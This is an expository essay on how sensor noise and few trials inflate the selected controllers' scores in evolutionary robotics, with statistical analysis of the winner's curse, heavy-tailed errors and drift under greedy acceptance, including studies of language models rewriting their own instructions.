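# Sensor noise and spurious fitness in evolved controllers

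## How a controller is evolved and where noise enters its score

In evolutionary robotics, a search program rather than an engineer designs a robot's control system. In each of tens or hundreds of rounds, the program runs many candidate controllers, scores them, discards the low scorers and makes altered copies of the high scorers. Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008), in *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, define the controller as the part of the robot that processes sensor information and produces motor commands. It is often a small neural network. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, trace the idea to Alan Turing in the 1950s and date the first experiments with autonomous robots to the early 1990s.

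Controllers are selected by their score, also called fitness. Because sensors are noisy and each controller gets only a few short trials, a controller can score highest without being the best at the task. Spurious fitness is the part of a score that the controller's true performance does not explain.

### The loop in a light-seeking robot

Finding a light source is a standard exercise in the field, and *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* (Meeden, 1998) used a very simple version of it. The robot was a Khepera, a disc 55 mm across with two driven wheels and eight infrared sensors that also measure light. It stayed in one place and could only turn. It had to face a lamp, and the experiment made this harder by randomly changing its heading every five time steps. The controller was a network with six inputs (the front light sensors), two hidden units and two outputs, one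 for the direction of the turn and one for its power. The network had sixteen connection weights and four biases, so the search only had to find a good set of twenty numbers.

The search began with a population of 25 random lists of twenty numbers, each defining a controller. Each evaluation ran a controller for 60 time steps and returned its average score. A tournament compared the scores of two randomly chosen members of the population and replaced the loser with a mutated copy of the winner, made by adding a random amount between −1 and +1 to each number. Each generation consisted of 25 tournaments, and the search in simulation ran for 50 generations. Many other experiments also use crossover, which mixes the numbers of two parents, but they too select controllers only by score.

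Meeden computed the score at each time step from the light readings, which run from 0 (brightest) to 525 (darkest):

score = balance × intensity × turning

Balance is 1 − |L − R|/525, where L and R are the average readings of the three left and the three right sensors. Intensity is 1 − C/525, where C is the average reading of the two front sensors. Turning is 0 if the robot applied no turning power and 1 otherwise. One successful controller averaged 0.818 in a test and dipped at every fifth step, when the knock came.

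Reinforcement learning works on the same problem but uses each trial differently. The rule that picks an action in each state is called the policy, and in a robot the controller defines the policy, according to *Policy Search in Continuous Action Domains* (2018). The learner receives rewards during the trial and tries to maximise their sum. An evolutionary search needs only that sum, and often only the order of the sums across the population. Most reinforcement learning algorithms use the separate rewards to estimate how valuable a state or an action is, or which small change to the network would raise the total, and they adjust one policy step by step instead of maintaining a population. The two approaches can overlap. In *Hoeffding and Bernstein Races for Selecting Policies in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search*, Heidrich-Meisner and Igel (2009) applied an evolutionary method to reinforcement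 learning tasks, and they consider ranking policies much less susceptible to noise than estimating their absolute performance or its gradient. The ranking still has to come from a limited number of noisy trials.

### Where the noise gets in

Noise can enter through the sensor readings the controller acts on. In *Seeing the Light*, Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1994) evolved a robot that steered by camera towards white paper targets. Even when the robot stood still, single pixel values varied by up to 2 units on a scale of 0 to 15. Such errors alter behaviour. If a light-seeking robot's left sensors briefly read too dark, it may turn right, away from the lamp. The resulting drop in score is accurate, because the robot really did face the wrong way.

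The errors of neighbouring sensors can be correlated, so they don't always average out. Meeden fixed two light sensors an inch apart, powered them from separate batteries and recorded both for a minute. The correlation between their readings was 5% with a 75-watt bulb one foot away, 85% with the bulb two feet away, and 98% in ambient light with the overhead lamps off.

Noise can also enter through the measuring channel, the sensors and calculations that turn behaviour into a score. An error here changes the score but not the behaviour. In Meeden's experiment the same six sensors fed both the controller and the scoring formula, so one bad reading could change both the robot's behaviour and its score. If every sensor reads 10 units too dark, L − R and therefore balance stay the same, but intensity drops by about 0.02. Harvey and colleagues kept the two channels separate. Their robot hung from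 a gantry that tracked its position, and only the scoring program received those positions. Wahde (2007), in *Evolutionary robotics*, calls a score internal if it uses only what the robot itself can sense, and external if it uses anything else, such as the robot's exact position. He explains that experiments on hardware normally have to use internal scores, because the robot must assess itself unless a person watches every trial.

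Starting conditions are the remaining source of noise. A robot that starts facing the lamp has an easier trial than one that starts facing away, and a controller with every sensor unplugged would still score differently from one start to the next. Harvey and colleagues ran each controller from the same corner at four different headings. The random knocks in Meeden's task have the same effect, since one controller may get gentle knocks and a competing one violent knocks. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel also list randomness in the robot's motion and in the reward signal. All of these add to score noise, the variation in score between repeated evaluations of the same controller.

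### Noise that averages out and bias that does not

Jin and Branke (2005), in *Evolutionary Optimization in Uncertain Environments*, write a noisy score as f(x) + z, where f(x) is the fixed quality of candidate x and z is a random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The average of N independent trials has an error of standard deviation σ/√N, so halving the error takes four times as many trials. They contrast this with the systematic error of an approximate model used in place of the real evaluation. The same candidate gets the same error every time, so resampling doesn't reduce it.

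Zero-mean sensor noise can bias the score. Suppose a light-seeker faces the lamp exactly, so that its left and right sensors receive equal light, and each sensor has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 5.8. The difference L − R then averages zero, with a standard deviation of 5.8 × √2, or about 8.2. But balance depends on the absolute value |L − R|, which cannot be negative and averages 8.2 × √(2/π), or about 6.5. This lowers the robot's balance factor by roughly 0.012 on average, and running more trials does not remove the loss. The bias is small and nearly the same for every well-aimed controller, so it would hardly disturb their ranking, unlike a bias that favours some controllers over others.

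### Luck, measurement error and dependence on conditions

Four quantities are needed to take spurious fitness apart. The score is the number that one evaluation returns. The expected score is the average that endless repetitions of the same evaluation would give. Task performance during evaluation is how well the controller does the intended task, on average, under the conditions of the evaluation, as a perfect instrument would measure it. True performance is the same thing under the conditions of use. Then:

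score − true performance = (score − expected score) + (expected score − task performance during evaluation) + (task performance during evaluation − task performance in use)

The first bracket is luck, the second is measurement error and the third is dependence on conditions. The equation holds for any controller because the middle quantities cancel, provided all four are on the same scale. It makes no predictions, but it sorts the causes by what reduces them. More trials reduce luck, a better instrument reduces measurement error, and only a change in the evaluation conditions reduces dependence on them. The closest published scheme is that of Jin and Branke, which separates noise in the score, errors in an approximate score and changes that occur after the optimisation.

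In an invented example, a light-seeking controller scores 0.85 in the evaluation that gets it selected for the next generation, but averages 0.80 over many repeats. An overhead camera that measures the robot's true heading, converted to the same scale, gives 0.74 for those repeats and 0.60 in the room where the robot is to work. The spurious fitness is the difference between 0.85 and 0.60, or 0.25, of which 0.05 is luck, 0.06 is measurement error and 0.14 is dependence on conditions. Any of the three can also be negative, so they can offset one another.

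A light-seeker can get lucky through a run of gentle knocks or a flicker in the readings that happens to raise its score. Luck matters most when the candidates hardly differ in ability, as at the start of a search. Harvey and colleagues found the scores of their first random population "dominated by noise", so they watched the robots and picked by eye one whose forward motion changed when the target came into view. Two runs that started from clones of this individual produced very fit controllers within ten generations, while two runs from random populations had made little progress after fifteen. They acknowledge that four runs prove little, and say that the random populations also did poorly because crossing two unrelated controllers nearly always yields a useless one. Selecting by score also favours good luck, so the top scorer is more likely than not to have been lucky (the winner's curse).

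Measurement error would show up in the light-seeker if its sensors were badly matched. Wahde cites a measurement on two sensors of the same type in which one had nearly twice the range of the other. Suppose the left sensors always read too dark. The readings then balance only when the robot faces slightly to the right of the lamp, and a controller that faces that way can outscore one that aims correctly in every trial. The rule that combines the trials can also bias the score. Harvey and colleagues used the worst of the four trials as the score, to encourage robustness. If four trials varied independently and normally around one mean, the worst would lie on average about one standard deviation below it, so an erratic controller loses more than a steady one of equal average ability. This bias is deliberate and often sensible. The best-known case of accidental bias is a circuit that was supposed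 to evolve into an oscillator but instead became a radio that picked up signals from nearby equipment.

A light-seeking controller depends on conditions if it turns towards the lamp in the laboratory but would turn towards a window elsewhere. Harvey and colleagues saw a similar problem when controllers that had evolved in daylight did not work well at night under artificial light, and vice versa. They report no figures, but the cause is fairly clear, because the light barely changed during each controller's evaluation, which lasted perhaps three minutes. Some of their other controllers relied on visual features besides the target, and when the starting position changed or the target moved, the robot tended to drive after light reflected on the walls. The noise level is also one of the conditions a controller can depend on. *Noise and The Reality Gap*, by Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, describes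 Khepera experiments in which some behaviour succeeded only in an overly noisy simulation.

When a controller is evaluated in simulation but used on a physical robot, its dependence on conditions is called the reality gap. Meeden moved her best simulated controllers to the real Khepera, and their scores dropped sharply. The physical score also came from the robot's own light sensors, so the drop combines a change in how well the robot aimed with a change in how its aim was measured.

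### Why a search runs so few trials

More trials would reduce the effect of luck on a score, but physical trials are slow. In the camera experiment, each generation had 30 controllers, each given four trials of about 25 seconds. That is 50 minutes of driving, but in practice a generation took about an hour and a half, even though the program cut some trials short. Since only the worst trial counted, it stopped a later trial as soon as its score beat an earlier one's, and it gave up on any controller that had not moved by a third of the way through a trial. Halving the random error of an average takes four times as many trials, which at that pace means six hours per generation and nearly four days for a run of fifteen generations.

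Repeating trials becomes less practical as searches get longer. In *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, Floreano and Mondada evolved a robot that returned to its battery charger, entirely on the physical machine and without human intervention. Floreano and Keller report that this search used 100 individuals over 200 generations, or about 20,000 evaluations. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, puts a typical run at hundreds of thousands. At 25 seconds each, 100,000 evaluations would occupy one robot continuously for 29 days, and ten trials for each would take most of a year. Simulation makes extra trials practical, but they take place under conditions that differ from those of use, so reducing the effect of luck on the score may make it more dependent on the simulated conditions.

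An experimenter usually cannot work out the right number of trials beforehand. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel point out that it can change during learning and from one candidate to the next, because a few trials are enough to identify a very bad controller, while ranking two good ones of nearly equal ability may take a great many.

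## Why the highest of many noisy scores overstates performance

Selecting by score favours luck as well as ability, so the controller with the highest score is probably better than average, but by less than its score suggests. This gap is simple to calculate if the noise is normally distributed and equally large for every controller. To isolate luck, we assume for now that measurement error and dependence on conditions are zero, so that a controller's expected score equals its true performance.

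### The winner's curse in one selection step

Suppose the true performances of N controllers are normally distributed around the population mean with standard deviation s. Each controller gets one evaluation, which adds an independent normal error with mean zero and standard deviation e. The variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²).

Let k(N) be the average value of the largest of N independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four, 1.77 for sixteen, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. On average, then, the winner's score lies above the population mean by

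k(N) × √(s² + e²)

To find out how much of this is real, consider all the controllers that might get a particular score. Their average true performance lies on the regression line of true performance on score, and the slope of that line is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the scores. The error is independent of true performance, so the covariance is s² and the slope is s²/(s² + e²). This is the reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between controllers. The search uses nothing but scores, so the same slope applies to the winner, whose expected true advantage is

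k(N) × √(s² + e²) × s²/(s² + e²) = k(N) × s²/√(s² + e²)

The rest of its lead, k(N) × e²/√(s² + e²), is luck. This is the winner's curse.

Among 100 controllers with s = 1 and e = 2, the winner scores 5.6 above the mean on average, but its true advantage is only 1.1, and roughly one winner in nine is worse than the average controller. Averaging four trials per controller halves e to 1. The winner then scores only 3.5 above the mean, but its true advantage rises to 1.8.

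| Trials per controller | Noise in the average | Reliability | Winner's score above the mean | True advantage | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.96 | 2.56 | 2.46 | 0.10 |

The best score in the population falls as selection improves, so an experimenter who judges a search by its best score would prefer the worst of these four procedures. Adding candidates, by contrast, raises both the winner's score and its true advantage. With 1,000 controllers and one trial each, the score rises to 7.2 above the mean and the true advantage to 1.4. The overstatement grows by the same factor as both, from 4.5 to 5.8.

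Reliability depends on the population as well as the sensors. If the controllers become more alike, s shrinks and the same noise accounts for more of the variance in scores. An experimenter can estimate reliability by evaluating every controller twice and correlating the two sets of scores. If the errors are independent, the expected correlation is s²/(s² + e²).

### Regression to the mean, breeding and decisions

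If the winner in the first row of the table is evaluated again, its new score will average 1.1 above the mean instead of 5.6, an effect called regression to the mean. The controller has not changed, although an experimenter might well blame the drop on a worn motor or a change in the light. The lowest scorer tends to improve when re-evaluated for the same reason.

Animal breeders use the same relation, which they call the breeder's equation, R = h²S. S is the amount by which the selected parents exceed the population average in some trait, such as milk yield, and R is the amount by which their offspring exceed it. The heritability h² is the share of the trait's variance that parents pass on. In an evolutionary search, reliability takes the place of heritability, and R is the expected advantage of an exact copy of the winner. Mutation and repeated selection complicate this over generations.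 In *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise* (1995), Miller and Goldberg used the statistics of the largest of several draws to predict how strongly a tournament selects when scores are noisy. Their model accurately predicted how fast a genetic algorithm converged on a simple test problem in which the score is the number of ones in a string of bits.

Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, after Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). An analyst who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, reproduced in the online article *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has a normal error with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, all of it error. The formula above gives the same answer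 with s = 0 and N = 3. Smith and Winkler also simulated options with different true values and found that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, as it does in the formula when s increases. Their 2007 correction replaced some wrong numbers but kept this qualitative result.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derived the formula for searches in which a language model rewrites its own instructions. In their experiments, the model repeatedly writes four new versions, and the search keeps the best one if it answers more questions correctly than the current version. The noise comes mainly from the small number of questions used for scoring. To check the formula, Hu and Tang also scored every candidate on 600 questions not used for selection. They split these questions at random into a small mock selection set and a larger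 set that stood in for true performance, picked the best candidate of each generation on the small set, and measured its lead over the others on both sets.

The ratio of the true lead to the measured lead should equal the reliability. Across nine settings and mock sets of 8 to 256 questions, the normal model's prediction differed from the observed ratio by 0.064 on average. With 16 questions, the true lead was between 1% and 51% of the measured lead, depending on the setting. The model overestimated the ratio where a few rewrites were extremely bad. Such failures increase s and therefore the calculated reliability, but spotting them doesn't help in choosing among the good candidates. The same would apply to a robot population in which a few controllers drive straight into a wall.

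Multiplying the winner's lead by the reliability gives a corrected estimate, which statisticians call shrinkage. In one test with 16 questions, Hu and Tang's version brought the winners' average lead to within 0.6 percentage points of the true one, compared with 5.0 points before the correction, but the reliability estimated from any single run was imprecise. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd and colleagues (2026) report that their more elaborate method, evaluated at Meta, removed more bias than existing ones even when the data departed substantially from its assumptions. When all the candidates have equal noise, shrinkage corrects the winner's score without changing which candidate wins.

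In Hu and Tang's model, errors that all the candidates share don't affect their ranking, so e includes only the part of the error that differs between candidates. In their data, that part made up roughly 44 to 60% of the error variance. The same reasoning applies to robots, so a light-seeking experiment can reduce the effect of luck by giving every controller the same starting headings and the same sequence of knocks.

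The winner's curse can also affect a single candidate when a search has an acceptance threshold. Suppose a new version is worse than the current one by one standard deviation of the noise, and the search keeps it only if it scores higher. The search usually rejects it. When the search accepts it, the measured improvement exceeds the true change by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, because only a large positive error could have led to its acceptance.

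### Unequal noise favours erratic controllers

So far we have assumed that every controller's score is equally noisy, so a higher score is better evidence of ability. But controllers often differ in consistency. One light-seeker may turn gently and score about the same in every trial, while another may swing violently and either lock on to the lamp or lose it.

Suppose a population contains 20 steady controllers, whose scores average 10 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 20 erratic ones, whose scores average 8 with a standard deviation of 4. Since k(20) is about 1.87, the best steady score is about 10.9 on average and the best erratic score about 15.5. If each controller gets a single trial, an erratic one gets the highest score more than 99% of the time, although every erratic controller has a lower true mean than every steady one. Averaging over repeated trials reduces this effect slowly.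 With four trials each, the highest average is about 10.5 for the steady group and 11.7 for the erratic group, and the two become roughly equal at about eleven trials each.

In this population, a higher score can be evidence of lower ability. A controller that scores 10.5 has an 86% chance of being steady, so its expected true performance is about 9.7. One that scores 12 is almost certainly erratic, and its expected true performance is about 8. Denrell and Liu (2012) describe this pattern in people's success in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, where noise and self-reinforcing advantages weaken the link between performance and ability. Shrinkage discounts an erratic controller's score more heavily, so it can change the choice of winner here, but only if the experimenter knows roughly how noisy each controller is.

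How much an evolutionary search favours erratic controllers depends on its selection rule. Goschin, Littman and Ackley (2011), in *The Effects of Selection on Noisy Fitness Optimization*, analysed three common rules for an infinite population without mutation or crossover:

- Proportional selection, which gives each individual a chance of reproducing in proportion to its score, leads to the type with the highest average score.
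- Truncation selection keeps a fixed top fraction of the population, and leads to the type with the highest score at that fraction. If the search keeps the top 10%, the type that takes over is the one whose best tenth of scores starts highest.
- Tournament selection may never settle, because three types can beat one another in a ring, as in rock-paper-scissors.

The result for truncation follows from how each type's share of the population changes. In every generation, the share is multiplied by the type's chance of scoring above the cut-off, divided by the fraction that the search keeps. As the more successful types spread, the cut-off rises. Eventually only one type scores above it often enough to maintain its share, and that type takes over.

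In the example, the best tenth of scores starts at about 10.6 for steady controllers and 13.1 for erratic ones, so a search that keeps the top 10% would end up with an erratic population. A search that keeps the top half would end up with a steady one, because the median score is 10 for steady controllers and 8 for erratic ones. The outcome switches when the search keeps about 28%. A tournament between two controllers, the rule in Meeden's light-seeking experiment, also favors steady controllers, since a steady controller beats an erratic one 69% of the time.

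Goschin and colleagues tested their theory with a dice game. A player rolls a die repeatedly and adds up the numbers, but loses everything on rolling a 4. Each individual in the population is a target total at which to stop. Targets of 17 and 18 give the highest average score, and a target of 11 gives the highest median. The theory predicts that a search that keeps the top tenth will arrive at 42, a target that nearly always ends in a score of zero but occasionally gives a very high one. Simulations with finite populations generally agreed with the theory's predictions, but the search needed more than 1,000 individuals to do so reliably when it kept the top tenth, while 200 were enough when it kept the top half.

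Scoring each controller by the worst of its four trials, as Harvey and colleagues did, would reverse the outcome in the example. The highest such score would typically be about 10.1 among the steady controllers and 8.7 among the erratic ones. Averaging the same four trials would still leave the erratic ones ahead. However, under the worst-of-four rule, the search may reject a controller that is better on average but has an occasional bad run.

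### When selecting harder stops helping

When every score has equal, normally distributed noise, picking the highest scorer from a larger pool of candidates always raises the winner's expected true performance, even if only slightly. This isn't guaranteed when the noise is heavy-tailed, which makes very large errors fairly common. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of an error exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. A power law is one example, where this chance might be proportional to 1/x³. Extreme values become rare much faster in a light-tailed distribution such as the normal.

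*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two theorems that apply to any selection by score, although the paper is mainly about training language models on imperfect rewards. The score is V + X, where V is a candidate's true value and X is an error independent of V. The theorems describe what happens to the average V of candidates that score at least t as t increases without limit.

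The theorem on heavy tails requires that V has a finite mean and that X is subexponential. This condition is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed, and it means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. V must also have a sufficiently lighter tail than X, meaning that for some p greater than 1, t^p × P(V > t)/P(X > t) approaches zero as t grows. Under these conditions, the average V of the selected candidates returns to the population average, so extreme selection is no better than picking at random.

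The theorem on light tails assumes that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) approaches zero as t grows, as it does for normal errors, and that V has a finite mean and no upper limit. Under these conditions, the average V of the selected candidates also grows without limit.

The difference comes from how much rarer an error becomes when it has to be one unit larger. Take two groups of candidates, one with true values below some number c and the other with true values above c + 1. To reach a score of t, a candidate in the lower group needs an error of at least t − c, while an error of t − c − 1 is enough for one in the upper group. If the errors are normal with standard deviation 1, an error above 5 is less than 1% as likely as one above 4, and the ratio keeps falling for larger errors. When the cut-off t is high enough, almost none of the selected candidates come from the lower group. This is true for any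 c, so the average true value of the selected candidates rises without limit as the cut-off rises.

With a 1/x³ tail, an error above 5 is about half as likely as one above 4, but an error above 41 is 93% as likely as one above 40. At high cut-offs, needing one more unit of error barely lowers a candidate's chance of passing, so better and worse candidates pass in nearly the same proportions as they occur in the population. Thomas and Kwa, in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, describe the same contrast in terms of the most likely way to reach a high score. Under normal distributions, a high score usually combines a fairly large true value with a fairly large error, because reaching it through either one alone would require an extremely improbable value. Under heavy-tailed distributions, either the true value or the error usually supplies nearly all of the score, and it is usually the error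 if the error has the heavier tail.

Exponential errors lie in between, because each extra unit of error reduces the probability by the same factor. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show that with such errors and true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average true value of the selected candidates rises with the cut-off and then stays constant. If the error instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than that of the true values, they suggest that selecting a fraction of candidates smaller than about e/s can be counterproductive. For a correlation of 0.99 between score and true value, this would mean keeping at least the top 14%.

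These theorems describe a limit, but a real search has a finite number of candidates, so Kwa and colleagues simulated picking the best of N for N from 1 to 65,536. In all but one extreme case, the true values had a standard deviation of 2 and the errors a standard deviation of 1, giving a reliability of 0.8. With normal errors, the winner's true value rose throughout. In five of six combinations with moderately heavy-tailed errors, it rose at first and then began to fall at an N between roughly 100 and 1,000. In the extreme case, where the error had infinite variance, selection never produced an appreciable gain. Even when reliability is high, the winner's true value can therefore fall if rare errors are large enough, and the decline can begin at numbers of candidates that evolutionary searches routinely reach.

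A faulty tracking system could produce a similar decline. Suppose that s = 1 and e = 0.5, but in one trial in a thousand the tracker loses the robot and adds 50 points to its score. The winner's expected true advantage is about 1.4 with 10 candidates and 2.0 with 100, but only 1.2 with 1,000, because at that point at least one candidate usually has a false reading and wins because of it. This error is not strictly heavy-tailed, since it never exceeds 50 points by much. With far more candidates, the search would start to pick the best of those with false readings, and the winner's true advantage would slowly rise again.

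### How far the theorems apply to controllers

The assumption that error and true value are independent is the weakest part of the argument. As long as it holds, selection can become useless but cannot make the expected result worse than a random choice. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample showing that light tails are not enough without independence. True values are normal with standard deviation 1. Candidates within one unit of the average are scored with a normal error of standard deviation 2, and the others are scored without error. The score is unbiased for every candidate, yet very high scores come almost entirely from the mediocre ones, and the average true value of the selected candidates goes back to zero. This is the same problem as with the erratic controllers, and here normal noise is enough to cause it.

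When errors depend on true values, selecting for high scores can even lower the average true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, constructed a case in which true values cannot fall below zero and candidates with low true values tend to have larger, heavy-tailed errors. Raising the cut-off score then drives the average true value of the selected candidates towards zero, the worst possible value. A physics simulator might behave like this if it broke down mainly when a robot moved badly and then reported enormous distances. Majka and El-Mhamdi also found that when true value and error are jointly normal, correlation between them does not cause this harm, provided the true values vary more than the errors.

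Many robot scores have natural limits, which rule out the extreme case. Meeden's score always lies between 0 and 1, so no error can exceed 1. Distance travelled, or time until the robot falls over, may have no such limit. An experimenter can impose one by capping the score, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic outcome. They also warn that a cap discards real differences when true performance is itself heavy-tailed, as with a trading program whose profits come from a few very large gains. Selection can still favour erratic controllers below the cap, because capping the score does not make them steadier.

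## What happens when noisy selection is repeated over generations

The winner's curse inflates the score of a single winner. In an evolutionary search, that winner is also the parent of the next generation, so a controller selected because of a lucky score can pass on its faults. How far these errors build up depends largely on whether the search re-evaluates the parent before comparing new controllers with it or reuses the parent's stored score.

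### How a search can lose ground while every step looks like progress

The simplest search keeps only one controller, the incumbent. In each generation it makes an altered copy, evaluates both, and replaces the incumbent if the copy scores higher by any margin. This rule is called greedy acceptance.

Suppose the incumbent is already so well tuned that every altered copy is truly 1 point worse, and the measured difference between the two has a normal error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The copy replaces the incumbent whenever the error in its favor exceeds 1 point, which happens in 42% of comparisons. The error then averages 4.6 points, so the copy appears 3.6 points better although it is 1 point worse. Over 20 generations, the search accepts about 8.4 copies, loses 8.4 points of true performance, and records gains of about 31 points. The record contains no losses because the search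 discards every copy that scored lower.

Averaging more trials shrinks the false gains much faster than the real loss:

| Trials per comparison | Error in the difference | Copies accepted in 20 generations | True change | Recorded gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 8.4 | −8.4 | +30.7 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 6.9 | −6.9 | +11.5 |
| 25 | 1.0 | 3.2 | −3.2 | +1.7 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.1 |

When the error in measured fitness is much larger than the harm done by one mutation, each comparison is close to a coin toss, and a few more trials hardly change that.

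Hu and Tang prove more generally that if every proposed change has the same negative true effect μ, and the search uses fresh test cases in each generation, true performance falls by |μ| × p per generation, where p is the chance that the best-looking candidate appears to beat the incumbent. Adding candidates raises p. If the search in the example tested four copies per generation instead of one, with independent errors, it would accept a copy in 89% of generations, lose about 18 points of true performance and record gains of about 86.

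The example is harsh in assuming that no alteration ever helps. Let the true effects vary around −1 point with a standard deviation of s. Greedy acceptance then breaks even when s is about 2.5, and when s is 3 it gains about 3.5 points in 20 generations while recording 37. It still accepts too much. If e is the standard deviation of the error in the difference, a copy with a measured gain g has an expected true effect of μ + r(g − μ), where r = s²/(s² + e²) is the reliability. This is positive only if

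g > −μe²/s²

With μ = −1, e = 5 and s = 3, the search should accept a copy only if it leads by at least 2.8 points. Using this margin would increase the gain from 3.5 points to about 4.8. With s = 1, the required margin is 25 points, so the search should almost never accept a copy.

The decline also has a limit, because more alterations improve the incumbent as it gets worse. The proof covers only a period in which the effects of the proposals stay the same.

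### Lock-in: a lucky score becomes a hurdle

So far the incumbent has received a new score in every comparison. This takes extra trials, so a search may instead score each controller once and store the result. If luck makes the incumbent's stored score 7 points too high, every later candidate starts 7 points behind, because the error of a measured gain is the candidate's error minus the incumbent's. Hu and Tang call this lock-in.

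In the example, an error of 5 points in the difference means an error of about 3.5 points in each score. With a stored score, a copy has to beat the highest score so far. If all the copies were as good as the original, 21 scores would include an average of 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/21, or about 2.6, new highs after the first score. The search accepts fewer copies than that because each accepted copy is worse than its parent. It loses less than 2.6 points on average instead of 8.4, and records a total gain of less than 7 instead of 31.

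An inflated stored score can also cause real improvements to be rejected. A copy that is truly 3 points better has a 73% chance of winning if both controllers are newly scored, but only a 13% chance of beating a stored score that is 7 points too high.

Arnold and Beyer (2001), in *Local Performance of the (1 + 1)-ES in a Noisy Environment*, analysed this trade-off for a search with one parent and one offspring on a smooth, bowl-shaped problem with infinitely many dimensions. A parent with a stored score becomes systematically overvalued, so the search accepts few offspring and can keep the same parent for long periods. Yet its expected progress per generation is greater than that of a search that re-evaluates the parent, and does not become negative under strong noise. Some searches adjust the size of their mutations based on the share of offspring that succeed, and Arnold and Beyer also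 found that overvaluation can make this adjustment useless. For a standard problem with strings of bits, Antipov and Doerr (2024), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, proved that a search with stored scores tolerates far more noise than one that re-evaluates the parent.

Reusing the same test cases has a similar effect to storing a score. If a program always gives the same answers to the same 16 questions, scoring it again does not remove its luck with those questions. A candidate can beat a lucky parent's score more easily if it inherits some of this luck, as it may when it answers most of the questions the same way.

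### Drift when language models rewrite instructions

The most detailed measurements of both effects come from Hu and Tang's self-improvement experiments, which used Qwen language models, mostly with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Each run started from a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." The model received the current instruction and four examples of its mistakes, then wrote four new versions of the instruction.

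Most proposals were harmful. The first rewrite often helped, but later ones improved on the incumbent only 4 to 39% of the time, depending on the setting, and on average they lowered the score on the 600 held-out questions by 0.2 to 13.5 points.

To isolate single decisions, Hu and Tang replayed them with freshly drawn questions. With 16 questions, the greedy rule accepted a new version in 44% of decisions, and 58% of the accepted versions were harmful. The average decision lowered true accuracy by 0.47 points (95% interval 0.03 to 0.82), which is the drift the theory predicts. With 128 questions, the average decision raised it by 0.50 points.

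The comparison of fresh and reused questions over complete runs covers only one setting, TREC with 64 questions, with three runs of each kind. The runs with fresh questions accepted 33 rewrites in total and gained 14.4 points, while those with reused questions accepted 16 and gained 21.3. This agrees with the theory, but three runs are few, and those with fresh questions also had fewer valid rewrites to choose from. Neither version ended below its starting point, because the early rewrites brought large real gains.

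Shawn (2026), in *PACE*, reports an overall loss of accuracy. A separate language model suggested edits to the prompts of small Qwen models, and the search kept any edit that raised the score on 40 mathematics problems. No large improvement was available in this setting, and scores varied even on the same problems because the models' answers were partly random. This greedy rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, of which 72 to 100% brought no improvement on 120 separate problems. Lucky scores would rarely beat a stored score that often, which suggests that the current prompt was tested again in each round. The smallest model lost 4.9 points, the middle one lost 3.1 with a large spread between runs, and the largest lost nothing. With three runs per model, the evidence that useless edits were often accepted is much stronger than the evidence for a loss of accuracy.

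### The pre-registered study

Hu and Tang had also seen a loss in three exploratory runs on Banking77, and they tested whether it would recur. They fixed their hypotheses and design in a written plan before the first of 336 runs. The new study used a different set of 600 held-out questions and eight runs per condition. It drew the examples of mistakes from a separate pool, so that the number of selection questions affected only the scoring. Each run reused its selection questions throughout. The results with greedy acceptance were:

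| Task and model size | Selection questions | True gain (points) | Final score minus true accuracy (points) | Harmful / accepted rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B | 16 | +13.7 | 17.3 | 4 / 22 |
| TREC, 1.5B | 256 | +24.2 | 1.4 | 8 / 46 |
| TREC, 7B | 16 | +14.0 | 16.6 | 3 / 19 |
| TREC, 7B | 256 | +20.4 | 1.3 | 16 / 54 |
| Banking77, 1.5B | 16 | −0.6 | 13.2 | 5 / 12 |
| Banking77, 1.5B | 256 | −0.5 | 2.7 | 12 / 21 |
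| GSM8K, 1.5B | 16 | +1.5 | 19.6 | 7 / 16 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 256 | +3.1 | 4.9 | 13 / 29 |

The final score overstated true accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four settings and narrowly missed significance on Banking77. Using 256 questions also produced better instructions on TREC, but not on GSM8K. The loss seen in the exploratory runs did not recur. In the Banking77 runs with 16 questions, true accuracy fell only slightly, by 0.6 points with an uncertainty of about the same size, but the measured scores rose by 12.5 points, so almost all of the recorded progress was false.

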